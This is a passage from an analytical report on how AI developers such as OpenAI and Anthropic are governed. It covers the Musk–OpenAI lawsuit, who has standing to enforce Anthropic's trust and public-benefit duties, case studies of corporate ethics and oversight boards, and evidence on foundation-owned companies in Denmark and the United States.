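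In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She accepted that Musk had standing as a donor who might have created a trust, but said it was "a toss-up" whether he had created one, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. If a trust existed, she wrote, fairness would favour blocking the change. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical, telling Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

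OpenAI tried again to end the case over standing in October 2025, arguing that Musk had not made the cash donations himself (OpenAI, 2025). He had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money once the donor pays it in. He had also given through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI while it waited for tax-exempt status. The judge ruled in January 2026 that Musk did not lose standing by using an intermediary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence about conditions on his donations unclear, but let him try to prove that OpenAI had promised to be open source and remain a nonprofit. She also dismissed two of his claims against Microsoft, leaving the claim that it had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

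The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had stripped the nonprofit of its resources and left Brockman with a $30 billion stake. The defendants answered that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, that OpenAI had spent them years earlier, and that he was suing to hold back a competitor.

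On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it, and immediately dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue. He said he did not realise OpenAI had broken its promises until late 2022, when Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion. The jurors did not give reasons, but the documents make their finding easy to understand. Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, almost four years before suing, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI.

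| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a donor who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it? | Yes, the judge ruled |
| Did giving through intermediaries remove Musk's standing? | No, the judge ruled |
| Did his gifts create a charitable trust? | Not decided |
| Did OpenAI break its promises? | Not decided |
| Did Microsoft help it to do so? | Not decided, but the judge dismissed the claim |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |

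So OpenAI won without any finding that it had kept its promises. Musk called the result a decision on "a calendar technicality." He was right that there was no ruling on the promises, but time limits protect people who rely on an arrangement that has gone unchallenged. By 2024, investors had put billions of dollars into a structure whose outline Musk had received six years earlier. The jury's finding concerned Musk's own delay, so it would not necessarily prevent an attorney general from bringing a similar claim.

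The rulings on standing may help other donors, but they come from one federal trial judge interpreting California law, and other courts can disagree. Few donors will have both emails setting out their conditions and enough money for a three-week trial. Even a complete victory would have enforced promises about how OpenAI used its assets, not a duty to build safe models. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped lawyers on both sides from arguing about AI safety and told them the trial was not about whether AI harms humanity.

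Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that his lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on competition law.

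### Who can sue the trustees

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, Delaware law allows its documents to name someone else who can enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can enforce the LTBT, and so can groups of its stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. Anthropic has not published the percentage or the period.

The people who can sue Anthropic's trustees are poorly suited to protecting the public's interest. Executives and investors would have much more reason to sue trustees for being too cautious than for approving everything the company did. A decision by the company to sue would normally come from its board, and the trustees elect most of the board's members. A group of stockholders worried about safety could perhaps bring a case, but they would first have to own enough stock for long enough to qualify.

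An attorney general might not be able to enforce the trust either. The trust must help Anthropic combine profit with its mission, so a court might not treat it as a charity. If someone with standing did sue, a judge could order the trustees to follow the trust's terms or remove them for a serious breach. But judges are usually reluctant to make trustees' decisions for them, and would probably not tell them whom to put on Anthropic's board.

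### Who could sue over a harmful release

Suppose a listed PBC releases a model that earns it $20 billion. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The directors had read a report warning of such attacks and voted for the release anyway.

An investor with $5,000 of shares cannot challenge the directors' balancing on her own. She would need 399 others with the same holding to reach the $2 million threshold. If the company lied about the model's safety and its share price later fell, she could sue for her loss under securities law, which has no such threshold. Winning would compensate her as an investor but would not enforce the company's public purpose.

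A pension fund with $50 million of shares could bring the case about balancing. It would probably lose, because the directors had informed themselves and the release was very profitable. Its chances would be better if the directors had voted without asking for any safety results. A judge might then stop the company from selling the model, though they would probably not have to pay damages. The fund would also be asking the court to end a business that was making it money.

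The patient's family and the hospital have no standing to enforce the public purpose, even though they suffered the harm. They would have to sue the company for negligence or a defective product, and prove that its conduct caused their losses even though criminals carried out the attack. Any damages would go to them. A hospital chain could buy $2 million of stock to meet the threshold in section 367, but a stockholder suing on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so the chain could challenge only later releases.

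An attorney general cannot enforce the balancing duty either, because section 367 lets only stockholders sue to enforce it and makes no exception for the state. An attorney general could still sue a company that broke consumer or business-practice law. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could also enforce their 2025 agreements and sue the OpenAI Foundation if it neglected its charitable purpose. No charity controls Anthropic, so they would have no equivalent claim there.

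## The record in other technology firms

Courts will rarely enforce an AI developer's duty to the public, so a lot depends on whether the company respects its overseers when they become inconvenient. The current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to have much of a record, but other technology firms have been trying similar ones for two decades. Some set up a body to advise or overrule their executives. At others, a nonprofit owns or runs the business, which reduces the influence of outside stockholders or removes them entirely, but someone still has to fund the business.

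### DeepMind's bid for independence

Before Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarising an article in the magazine *1843*, reports that the agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI the laboratory might build. On paper, the board's power goes further than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

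However, the board would gain its greatest power only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI. DeepMind declined to say who the members were. According to 9to5Google, they were rumoured to include all three of DeepMind's founders. The founders understood the technology, but they were not disinterested, because they had just sold their company to Google and gone to work for it.

The founders seem to have found the agreement insufficient, because they spent years asking Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). According to The Verge Today, they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they were working on. Google replied that giving DeepMind more independence made no sense after putting so much money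 into it. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind could have refused Google's offer in 2014, but it lost most of its leverage when it accepted. By 2021 Google owned the company and paid for its researchers and computers, and every year of funding gave Google another reason to keep DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, which ended the campaign for independence.

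The founders had reportedly also made a ban on military use a condition of the sale. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a 2026 essay, the researcher Alex Turner describes resigning after Google gave the Pentagon access to its AI without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says nobody dealt with it before Google signed. He is not a neutral witness, since he left in protest. But a board that controlled only AGI could not have stopped that contract, even if Google had kept every promise about AGI.

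### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented the council as an addition to the company's internal procedures for following its AI principles. Its eight members had no power to stop a product. Google asked them for advice on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to Time.

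The council collapsed over its membership. Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding that Google remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that another member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on April 4 by adding a note to the top of its original announcement.

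The council existed too briefly to show whether Google's executives would have taken its advice. Its end does show how easily a company can get rid of a body with no legal existence of its own. It also shows that overseers need the staff to accept them, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Google said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions, but its parent, Alphabet, still has no outside overseer with power over its AI models.

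### Axon's armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but Axon had committed to consult it. The arrangement seemed to work for several years. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. Members who later resigned wrote that they had seen their influence in some of the company's decisions (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

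The board then spent more than a year on a proposal to test drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only in narrow circumstances where a drone might avoid the need for a gun. The members voted 8–4 against even this limited trial, AI News reports. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop armed drones to stop mass shootings. Smith had been promoting the idea since at least 2019, according to Fortune (2022). The board's members told The Markup (2023) that the board had never considered such drones as a response to mass shootings.

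Members of Axon's ethics board pleaded with the company to pull back before it announced its plan to build Taser-equipped drones. On June 6, 2022, nine of the 12 members resigned, saying in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon halted the project, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported.

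So a public resignation constrained Axon after a formal vote had failed to. Respected experts improve a company's reputation by working with it, and they can damage that reputation by resigning publicly. But they can resign only once, and afterwards they have no influence over the company's decisions. By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones. In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces.

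### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike these advisory bodies, Meta's Oversight Board can give the company orders. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018 while facing widespread anger about privacy and hate speech. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, whether they come from a full review, an urgent one or a short summary. The board's recommendations on general policy are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

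The Oversight Board gets its money through a trust. Meta announced $130 million for it in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. According to the board, the contributions are irrevocable and can pay only for its work, so Meta can't take them back over a ruling it dislikes. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters, although Tech Economy puts the figure at $35 million. Meta added $13 million in May 2026. If none of these sums overlap, they total at least $383 million.

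The board decides very few cases with that money. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals. Social Media Today reports that it overturned Meta's original decision about 90% of the time, but the board chooses which cases to hear, so this figure doesn't measure Meta's overall error rate. In 2024 it decided 53 cases, according to Meta, and 19 of those were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the board picked the case. The board therefore did not have to force Meta to do anything in more than a third of its rulings. Its involvement still helped the users concerned, since Meta might otherwise never have looked at their posts again.

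The recommendations affect many more people, but it is harder to say how many Meta has adopted:

| Source | Recommendations | Share adopted | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's report for late 2024 | 292 | 80% | Those Meta had promised to carry out or was still assessing |
| Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* | 317 | 74% | Those finished, in progress, or covering work Meta said it already did |
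| Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* | More than 300 | 75% | Those the board describes as implemented |

Probably well under 75% of the work Meta finished was due to the board, but some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove many posts that contained the Arabic word "shaheed," loosely translated as "martyr," near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the board's advice, the board's data team found that the number of daily posts with the word and over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) is sceptical of the project but credits the board with meaningful independence and real reforms.

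### Meta changes its rules without asking

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its content rules and announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. Meta did not consult the Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The board's binding power applies to individual posts, so it could not block a change of policy.

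The board responded in April, when it published its first decisions since the change. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it complained that Meta had acted "hastily" and had not said publicly what checks, if any, it had made on the effects on human rights. The new rules had not altered the outcome of those cases. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the board seemed to be growing more tolerant of harmful speech. That could mean the board was adjusting to Meta, which funds it, but the article draws on only six decisions, and members can change their views for honest reasons.

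Later that year Meta did ask the board for advice, but only on which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad. Since Meta had not asked whether it should expand the programme at all, the board said that it "neither endorses nor opposes this approach," as Just Security notes. The board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, warned of risks in repressive countries, in some elections and during conflicts. The board asked Meta to report every six months on the criteria it was using. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it was implementing this "in part" and intended to keep the board informed.

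By September 2026 Meta was preparing to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said that it had not yet received the first report, and that some of these countries had the risks it had warned about. Meta had not clearly broken its word, because a test is not a full launch and the board had itself recommended testing first. But Meta had referred to phasing out fact-checking, and The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants the notes to become its standard way of adding context. The board urged Meta to keep both fact-checking and the notes, partly because the people who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

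In October the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing activists' accounts before the US midterm elections and restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for office. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. Four years after that election, Meta still had no measures that showed whether its enforcement worked.

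### A trust that needs topping up

In March 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, written for Meta by Louise Turner (2026), called the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Two weeks later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts, according to Platformer, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. One option was for the board's trust to create a new body that would work for other platforms.

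Platformer's sources blamed changing priorities and the cost of Meta's AI data centres, not anger at the board's rulings. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) notes that the news followed a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its content moderation system. A company losing interest in moderation has less use for a board that reviews it, even if nobody wants to punish the members.

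The $13 million followed in May. Carozza, the board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. At the rate Meta pledged in 2024, $13 million would last about five months, so the board must be relying on earlier money, a smaller budget or both. The irrevocable trust protects the board from losing its funding overnight, but Meta can still let the money run out.

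### Mozilla, Raspberry Pi and Signal

A nonprofit that fully owns its business may still come to depend on a company that supplies most of its revenue. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser, so no outside investor can vote on the corporation's board. But Google, which makes the leading rival browser, Chrome, pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox earns about 90% of the corporation's revenue and that about 85% of this comes from Google. Google therefore supplies about 77% of the corporation's revenue.

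Muhlheim was testifying because the US government had won an antitrust case over Google's monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted the court to ban payments like the one to Mozilla. Mozilla campaigns for an open and competitive web, but it opposed the ban, and Muhlheim warned that the ban could put Firefox out of business. The argument was respectable, since losing an independent browser is unlikely to help competition, but no one can know whether Mozilla would have opposed the ban without the money. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, so Mozilla could keep receiving the money it depends on.

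Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox, but Mozilla has still acted against Google's interests. Firefox began blocking many advertising trackers by default in 2019, although Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. Mozilla also replaced Google with Yahoo as the default in the United States in 2014, then switched back three years later. Having another possible buyer for the default position gives Mozilla some freedom to refuse Google.

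Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers, originally to help children learn programming. Its owner, a British education charity called the Raspberry Pi Foundation, kept a little under half of the shares when the company listed in London in June 2024. The charity remains by far the largest stockholder, but under British listing rules, a company is expected to operate independently of a stockholder that powerful. The rules protect small investors but also limit how far a charity can steer the business.

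The best test of the charity's influence was the chip shortage of 2022, before the listing, when the charity still owned most of the company. Raspberry Pi gave priority to businesses that built its computers into their products, and many hobbyists had to wait. The company explained that those businesses' livelihoods depended on supply. The choice was defensible, but an ordinary profit-seeking owner would probably have made it too. Raspberry Pi sells to many customers, so no single one has as much influence over it as Google has over Mozilla.

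Signal, a private messaging app, has no stockholders and carries no advertising. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, helped start the nonprofit behind it in 2018. By the end of that year he had lent the nonprofit about $105 million, interest-free and repayable in 2068. Signal also asks its users for donations, and in 2023 it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025.

When Britain was considering a law that could have made messaging services scan encrypted messages, Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. A company with investors would have found it harder to make that commitment. But the pressure came from a government, and Acton, Signal's biggest lender, had funded it because he wanted private messaging. Nobody has seen what Signal would do if its biggest lender disagreed with its mission.

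### What decided each case

| Case | Power | Money | Information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Sole control of any AGI | Google funded the laboratory | Founders, if members, knew the technology | Google refused independence in 2021 and merged the laboratory in 2023 |
| Google's council | Advice | No endowment | Whatever Google shared | Google ended it after nine days |
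| Axon's board | Advice, with a promise to consult | No endowment | A year of study, but not of the plan Axon announced | Nine of 12 resigned, and Axon halted the drone |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Orders on posts, advice on policy | Irrevocable trust that Meta tops up | Answers from Meta, but less access than it wants | Meta bypassed it in 2025, and may stop funding it after 2028 |
| Mozilla | Foundation owns the company | About 77% from Google | An owner's access | Opposed a ban on Google's payments |
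| Raspberry Pi | Charity is the largest stockholder | Many customers | A large stockholder's access | No public clash between charity and investors |
| Signal | Nonprofit runs the app | Gifts and a large loan | Runs the app itself | Threatened to leave Britain over encryption |

The companies were most willing to give up power when doing so affected them least, as with decisions about single posts or about an AGI that did not exist yet. Axon's is the only advisory body known to have stopped a plan that executives were determined to carry out, and it did so when its members resigned.

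This record is only partly a warning about Anthropic and OpenAI. The LTBT and the OpenAI Foundation have power over directors, which neither Google's council nor Axon's ethics board had. Public failures are also easier to find than quiet successes, such as Axon keeping facial recognition off its cameras for years. DeepMind is the closest comparison, because it was building the same technology and needed someone else's computers. Its experience suggests that overseers should get their powers before the company depends on a funder, and that those powers should cover the company's existing models.

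How much an organisation depends on one payer is partly a matter of how long it could last without that payer. Suppose an organisation spends all its revenue each year but has savings worth two years of spending. If it lost a payer that supplied 77% of its revenue, the savings would fill the gap for about two years and seven months. If the payer had supplied 25%, they would last eight years. An AI developer could also save money, but it can't save up computing power, so a supplier that cut it off would stop its training runs at once, however much cash it had.

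Gifts and loans like Signal's could not pay for a frontier developer. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, about 2,800 times what it costs to run Signal for a year. Raising that much brings in investors and suppliers who would lose a great deal if a model were delayed, and none of these smaller organisations has had to resist pressure on that scale.

An overseer, however, costs about as much to run at a huge company as at a small one. An endowment of $750 million, about 0.5% of what Anthropic has raised, would provide $30 million a year if it paid out 4% annually. That is as much as Meta promised its Oversight Board in 2024, and the overseer would not have to ask the company for more. Meta could have afforded such an endowment in 2019, but it paid in instalments, and the board's members now have to negotiate over what happens after 2028.

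## Long-run evidence from companies controlled by foundations

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882. It is an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that holds enough votes to control a business. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define such foundations as "independent self-governing entities without owners." Denmark has about 1,300 of them (Eisenberg 2026, *Fonde får friere tøjler*), and they control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies (Hansmann and Thomsen 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*). Foundations also own the German companies Bosch and Bertelsmann.

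### How a foundation controls a company

A founder usually creates the foundation late in life and gives it shares in the company. Under Danish law the founder cannot take the gift back. The founder writes the charter and picks the first board, whose members then generally choose their own successors. At Carlsberg, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's board instead. The directors in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample received a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year and no stock options. A government regulator checks that directors follow the law and the charter but cannot interfere in business decisions. Private parties generally have no standing to sue the directors.

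Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors and have no personal stake in the company. But a Danish foundation usually owns shares that pay dividends, so it gets richer when the company does, while the LTBT has no claim on Anthropic's profits. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, is closer to the Danish model. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also abolish the trust, whereas a Danish foundation generally can't dissolve while its purpose is still valid.

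A foundation's charter typically requires its directors to keep the company going and to give money to good causes if enough is left over. Directors seem to take the founder's wishes seriously. The chair of one large foundation told Ferslev (*Louis-Hansen satser på fondsmodellen i skyggen af Novo*, 2026) that making decisions was like having long conversations with a dead person.

### Do they last longer?

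Hansmann and Thomsen summarise studies covering 1982 to 2008 in which Danish foundation-owned companies were, on average, about as profitable as others. They would be expected to waste money and fall behind if, as Fama and Jensen feared, nobody with a stake watched their managers. The comparison may make foundation-owned companies look better than they are, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the Danish figures. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their peers, and larger ones better.

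The most detailed study of how these companies behave is by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. They compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, leaving out financial firms. They also made a separate comparison with family-owned companies, which people often praise for thinking long-term. The last column of the table adjusts for differences such as size, profits and industry, except in the row on survival:

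| Measure | Foundation-owned | All others | Foundation-owned compared with family-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Higher |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 6 percentage points higher |
| Top managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 fewer |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher |

The figures on managers look contradictory because foundation-owned companies have more managers who could leave. Once the researchers adjusted for this, foundation-owned companies lost 0.07 fewer managers a year than all other companies. But the difference disappeared after a loss-making year, and foundation-owned companies then lost more managers than family-owned ones. The study doesn't show whether those managers resigned or the board dismissed them, but it suggests that foundations are patient with managers mainly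 while the company is making money.

Foundation-owned companies differ very little from others in long-term behaviour, and the difference comes mostly from their cautious finances. On the investment part of the index, they scored no better than family-owned companies and worse than other large companies.

The gap in survival is much bigger, but the foundations did not necessarily cause it. Founders often set up a foundation around 30 years after starting the company, so a company that failed early could not become foundation-owned. To account for this, the researchers also compared only companies that had survived to age 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others.

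This deals with the early failures but not with the founders' choices. Founders who want their company to last forever, and have built one that might, are more likely to give it to a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that such selection explains part of their results. The study also counts a company as gone if another company buys and absorbs it. Foundations usually refuse to sell, which explains some of the gap. For an AI developer, this refusal could be the most useful part, since a safety-minded company could lose its mission if a less careful rival bought it.

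A correction published the next year disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind the study (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*). Readers should have been told this from the start, because the study is about foundations of this kind. The funding does not make the figures wrong, and the article is open about its weaknesses.

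Draheim and Franke's *Foundation owned firms* (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany relied more heavily on labour than similar companies did. That could mean that the foundations protect jobs or that they tolerate overstaffing.

### Distance between the two boards

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of the selection problem by comparing foundations with one another. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, each with a foundation that held most of the votes. At 39% of them, the boards of the foundation and the company overlapped completely, while others had separate directors, staff and offices.

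Companies with no more than two directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while those with three or more earned 3.8%. The researchers also scored each company from 0 to 5 for features that put distance between it and its foundation, such as separate offices and outside stockholders. Each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%.

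A profitable company can more easily afford separate offices and outside directors, so profits might have caused the distance. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 distance scores for 84 of the companies. Higher scores predicted higher profits five to ten years later, whereas companies that were more profitable in 1998 tended to have lower scores later. This is decent evidence that distance helps. But when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. This was a weak test because boards changed so little in five years.

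Returns were highest where the foundation and company boards shared some members, usually one or two, who made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about them. Only about eight companies were in that group, so this is weak evidence for advising Anthropic to put a trustee on its board.

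Denmark's foundation-owned banks had the opposite arrangement. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed companies under foundations, and it required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Many ordinary banks failed too, and Hansmann and Thomsen give no comparison group. But a bank's failure hurts many people besides its stockholders, so this evidence is closer to the problem with AI than the figures on breweries and shipping are.

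Denmark dropped the requirement in 2011. The Danish governance code now recommends that most of a foundation's directors stay off the boards of the companies it controls, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance*. The OpenAI Foundation would not meet that recommendation.

Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, so their results don't show that separate boards would make OpenAI safer. They think distance works by making a foundation's directors see the company as its owner would, and so pay more attention to its results. They even suggest that a charitable purpose gives a foundation a kind of profit motive, because the company's earnings fund its grants. More distance might therefore make the directors of OpenAI's foundation more attentive without making them more cautious. Their caution would depend on whether they thought their job was to protect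 the investment or the public.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Wegovy and Ozempic. Through a holding company, the foundation has 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Its equity stake is about as large as the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group.

By October 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen 56% in a year. It had replaced its chief executive that summer, and the foundation now wanted to replace much of the board too. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation insisted on a more extensive change (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, said the board had been too slow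 to recognise changes in the American market. "It was a matter of speed and scope, basically, that we disagreed on," he said (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*).

The directors accepted that the foundation had the votes. On October 21, the chair, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election, which left five of the 12 in place. Stockholders elected four new directors on November 14, with Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve for two or three years and find a successor. He also continued to chair the foundation.

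The foundation, with little more than a quarter of the shares, took 24 days to replace most of the board of a company with about 78,500 employees, whereas Anthropic's trust took at least five months to fill one seat. The foundation had some trouble finding people. One candidate withdrew before the vote, and the foundation left other seats to be filled the following March.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained from the vote on the new directors, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against them, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction, and that she would never do what Sørensen did (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Sørensen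 gave up some of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful by chairing both boards.

OpenAI's directors also had the legal power they needed in 2023, but they lost within four days. They were dismissing a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation was supporting a new chief executive and trying to restore growth. Even investors who disliked the foundation's methods wanted the same result. The foundation also needed the recovery itself, because its holding company's results influence how much it can give away, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The holding company's assets fell by 34% that year, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34 in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. The case is good evidence that a foundation can replace directors who are losing money, but an AI overseer might have to replace directors whose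 decisions are very profitable.

### The sale of Hershey

Foundation control is rarer in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. A trust that supports a school for needy children in Pennsylvania still controls Hershey, the chocolate maker. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments.

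Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He persuaded a court to block it temporarily. The trustees then abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65.00.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these movements to estimate what the trust's control cost. Their event study compared the share's movement after each piece of news with the movement expected without it. They found an unexpected rise of over 25% on the announcement and an unexpected fall of nearly 12% after the cancellation, according to Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet*. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth and cost the trust roughly $850 million.

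Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one incident at one company, and note that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the attempted sale. Their reply is a fair warning against generalising from Hershey, but it does not refute the estimate, because a company can do well and still be worth more to a buyer. A better objection is that a share price reflects only investors' gains. If a buyer had planned to close Hershey's local factories, some of the $2.7 billion would have come from losses to workers and the town.

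The attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", a claim that Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls novel and criticises sharply. The claim would help anyone who wanted to stop the OpenAI Foundation from selling its control to investors. But in 2002 "the public" meant, in practice, the people of one state in an election year, and an official who can preserve a charity's control can also use that power to protect local jobs. California's agreement with OpenAI requires notice before the company moves its headquarters out of the state, which has little to do with whether AI benefits humanity.

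### How much of this applies to AI

Thomsen and colleagues warn that ownership by an industrial foundation doesn't suit every business, because it requires plenty of equity and enough cash to finance much of the company's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead raised huge sums from outsiders, and their overseers have to worry about the next round of funding in a way that Carlsberg's do not.

Most of the Danish founders are also long dead. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that directors work hard for little money partly because they see themselves as the founder's heirs. If they are right, this motive could help an AI company keep its mission for generations, but it may not help much now. Anthropic's founders are alive and running the company, so a trustee who wants to follow their wishes can ask them directly, but they are also the people the trustee is supposed to check.

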